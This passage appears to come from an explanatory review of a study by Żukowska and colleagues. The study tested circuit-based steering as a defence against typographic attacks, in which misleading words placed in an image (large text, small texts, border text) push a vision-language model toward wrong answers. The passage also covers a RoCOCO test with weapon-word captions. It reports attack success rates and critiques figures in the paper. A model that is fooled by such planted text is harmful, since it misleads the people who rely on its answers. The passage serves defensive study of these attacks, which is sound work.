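| Many small texts | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Text around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

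Żukowska and colleagues report results at the steering strength that cuts attack success by 90%, so the size of that fall partly reflects their choice of strength. For large text, steering recovers 15.3 of the 22.3 points of accuracy lost to the attack. On many of the remaining images, the model stops answering with the written word but still gives a wrong answer.

Steering also lowers accuracy on clean images, so whether it helps overall depends on how common attacks are. By the table's figures for large text, it raises overall accuracy if more than about 7% of images carry misleading text. For border text, the threshold is about 40%. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that steering against border text lowers clean accuracy more because border text changes the image more intrusively. The direction they estimate may include the appearance of the border itself, and removing that direction could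 damage the model's representation of what an ordinary photograph shows near its edges.

### Steering random edges instead

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the procedure on random sets of edges, each the same size as the real circuit. As they increased the steering strength, accuracy fell about as much as with the real circuits, but attack success fell much less, and less consistently. Random sets can include some of the circuit's edges, so they also drew sets entirely from outside it. Steering those edges up to the middle layers barely reduced attack success, and at high strengths it raised attack success above that of the unsteered model.

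These controls apply the same kind of change in different places, so the improvement is hard to attribute to general damage. Steering only the edges that lead into early layers reduced attack success, which suggests that the circuits capture the text's influence well before the model produces its answer.

It is less clear how far the correction extends, partly because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In a separate table of unsteered attacks, those using the word "espresso" succeed on 47.1% of images with large text, 76.6% with small texts and 79.7% with border text. In the steering results, the unsteered success rate for "espresso" is about 46% for all three layouts, and other words show the same pattern. The researchers may have tested every circuit on images with large text, which would be evidence that circuits found with one layout work on another, but the paper presents the results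 as three separate kinds of attack.

The results, averaged over 20 circuits and random batches of images, support a correction for attacks with known words. Żukowska and colleagues don't report whether a circuit found with "orange" also stops attacks that use "espresso". Someone defending a real system wouldn't know the word in advance, so this would be the most useful test of whether the correction works on new attacks.

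### Harmless photographs and captions about weapons

A test on a different task gives better evidence that a correction can carry over. In the RoCOCO benchmark, a model must pick the right caption for a photograph from many candidates, some of which contain added words for dangerous things. Żukowska and colleagues used circuits for three ImageNet classes (assault rifle, revolver and rifle) and steered the model away from the corresponding directions while it processed harmless photographs. This cut mismatches with the altered captions by more than half, a much larger reduction than steering random edges gave.

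The model didn't become worse at finding the right caption. With the rifle circuit at a strength of 0.4, it ranked a correct caption first for 43.47% of photographs, up from 40.42%. Average recall, which combines the results for the top one, five and ten captions, rose from 62.74% to 64.37%. Using random edges instead raised it to 63.30%, so part of this gain isn't specific to the circuit. For the other two weapons, average recall was about the same with the circuit as with random edges.

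A strength of 0.3 gave a better balance for the rifle circuit. Average recall rose further, to 65.23%, while mismatches were only slightly more common, at 5.59% instead of 4.86%. At this strength, all three circuits did better than random edges on both measures.

Here the correction holds on new images and even on a task other than the weapon classification from which the circuits came. But the safety measure covers only photographs without weapons. A model that could no longer recognise a rifle would also do well on it, but would fail to match a photograph of a rifle with an accurate caption. Testing the steered model on photographs that contain weapons would show whether steering removed only false detections of danger or also the ability to recognise real danger.
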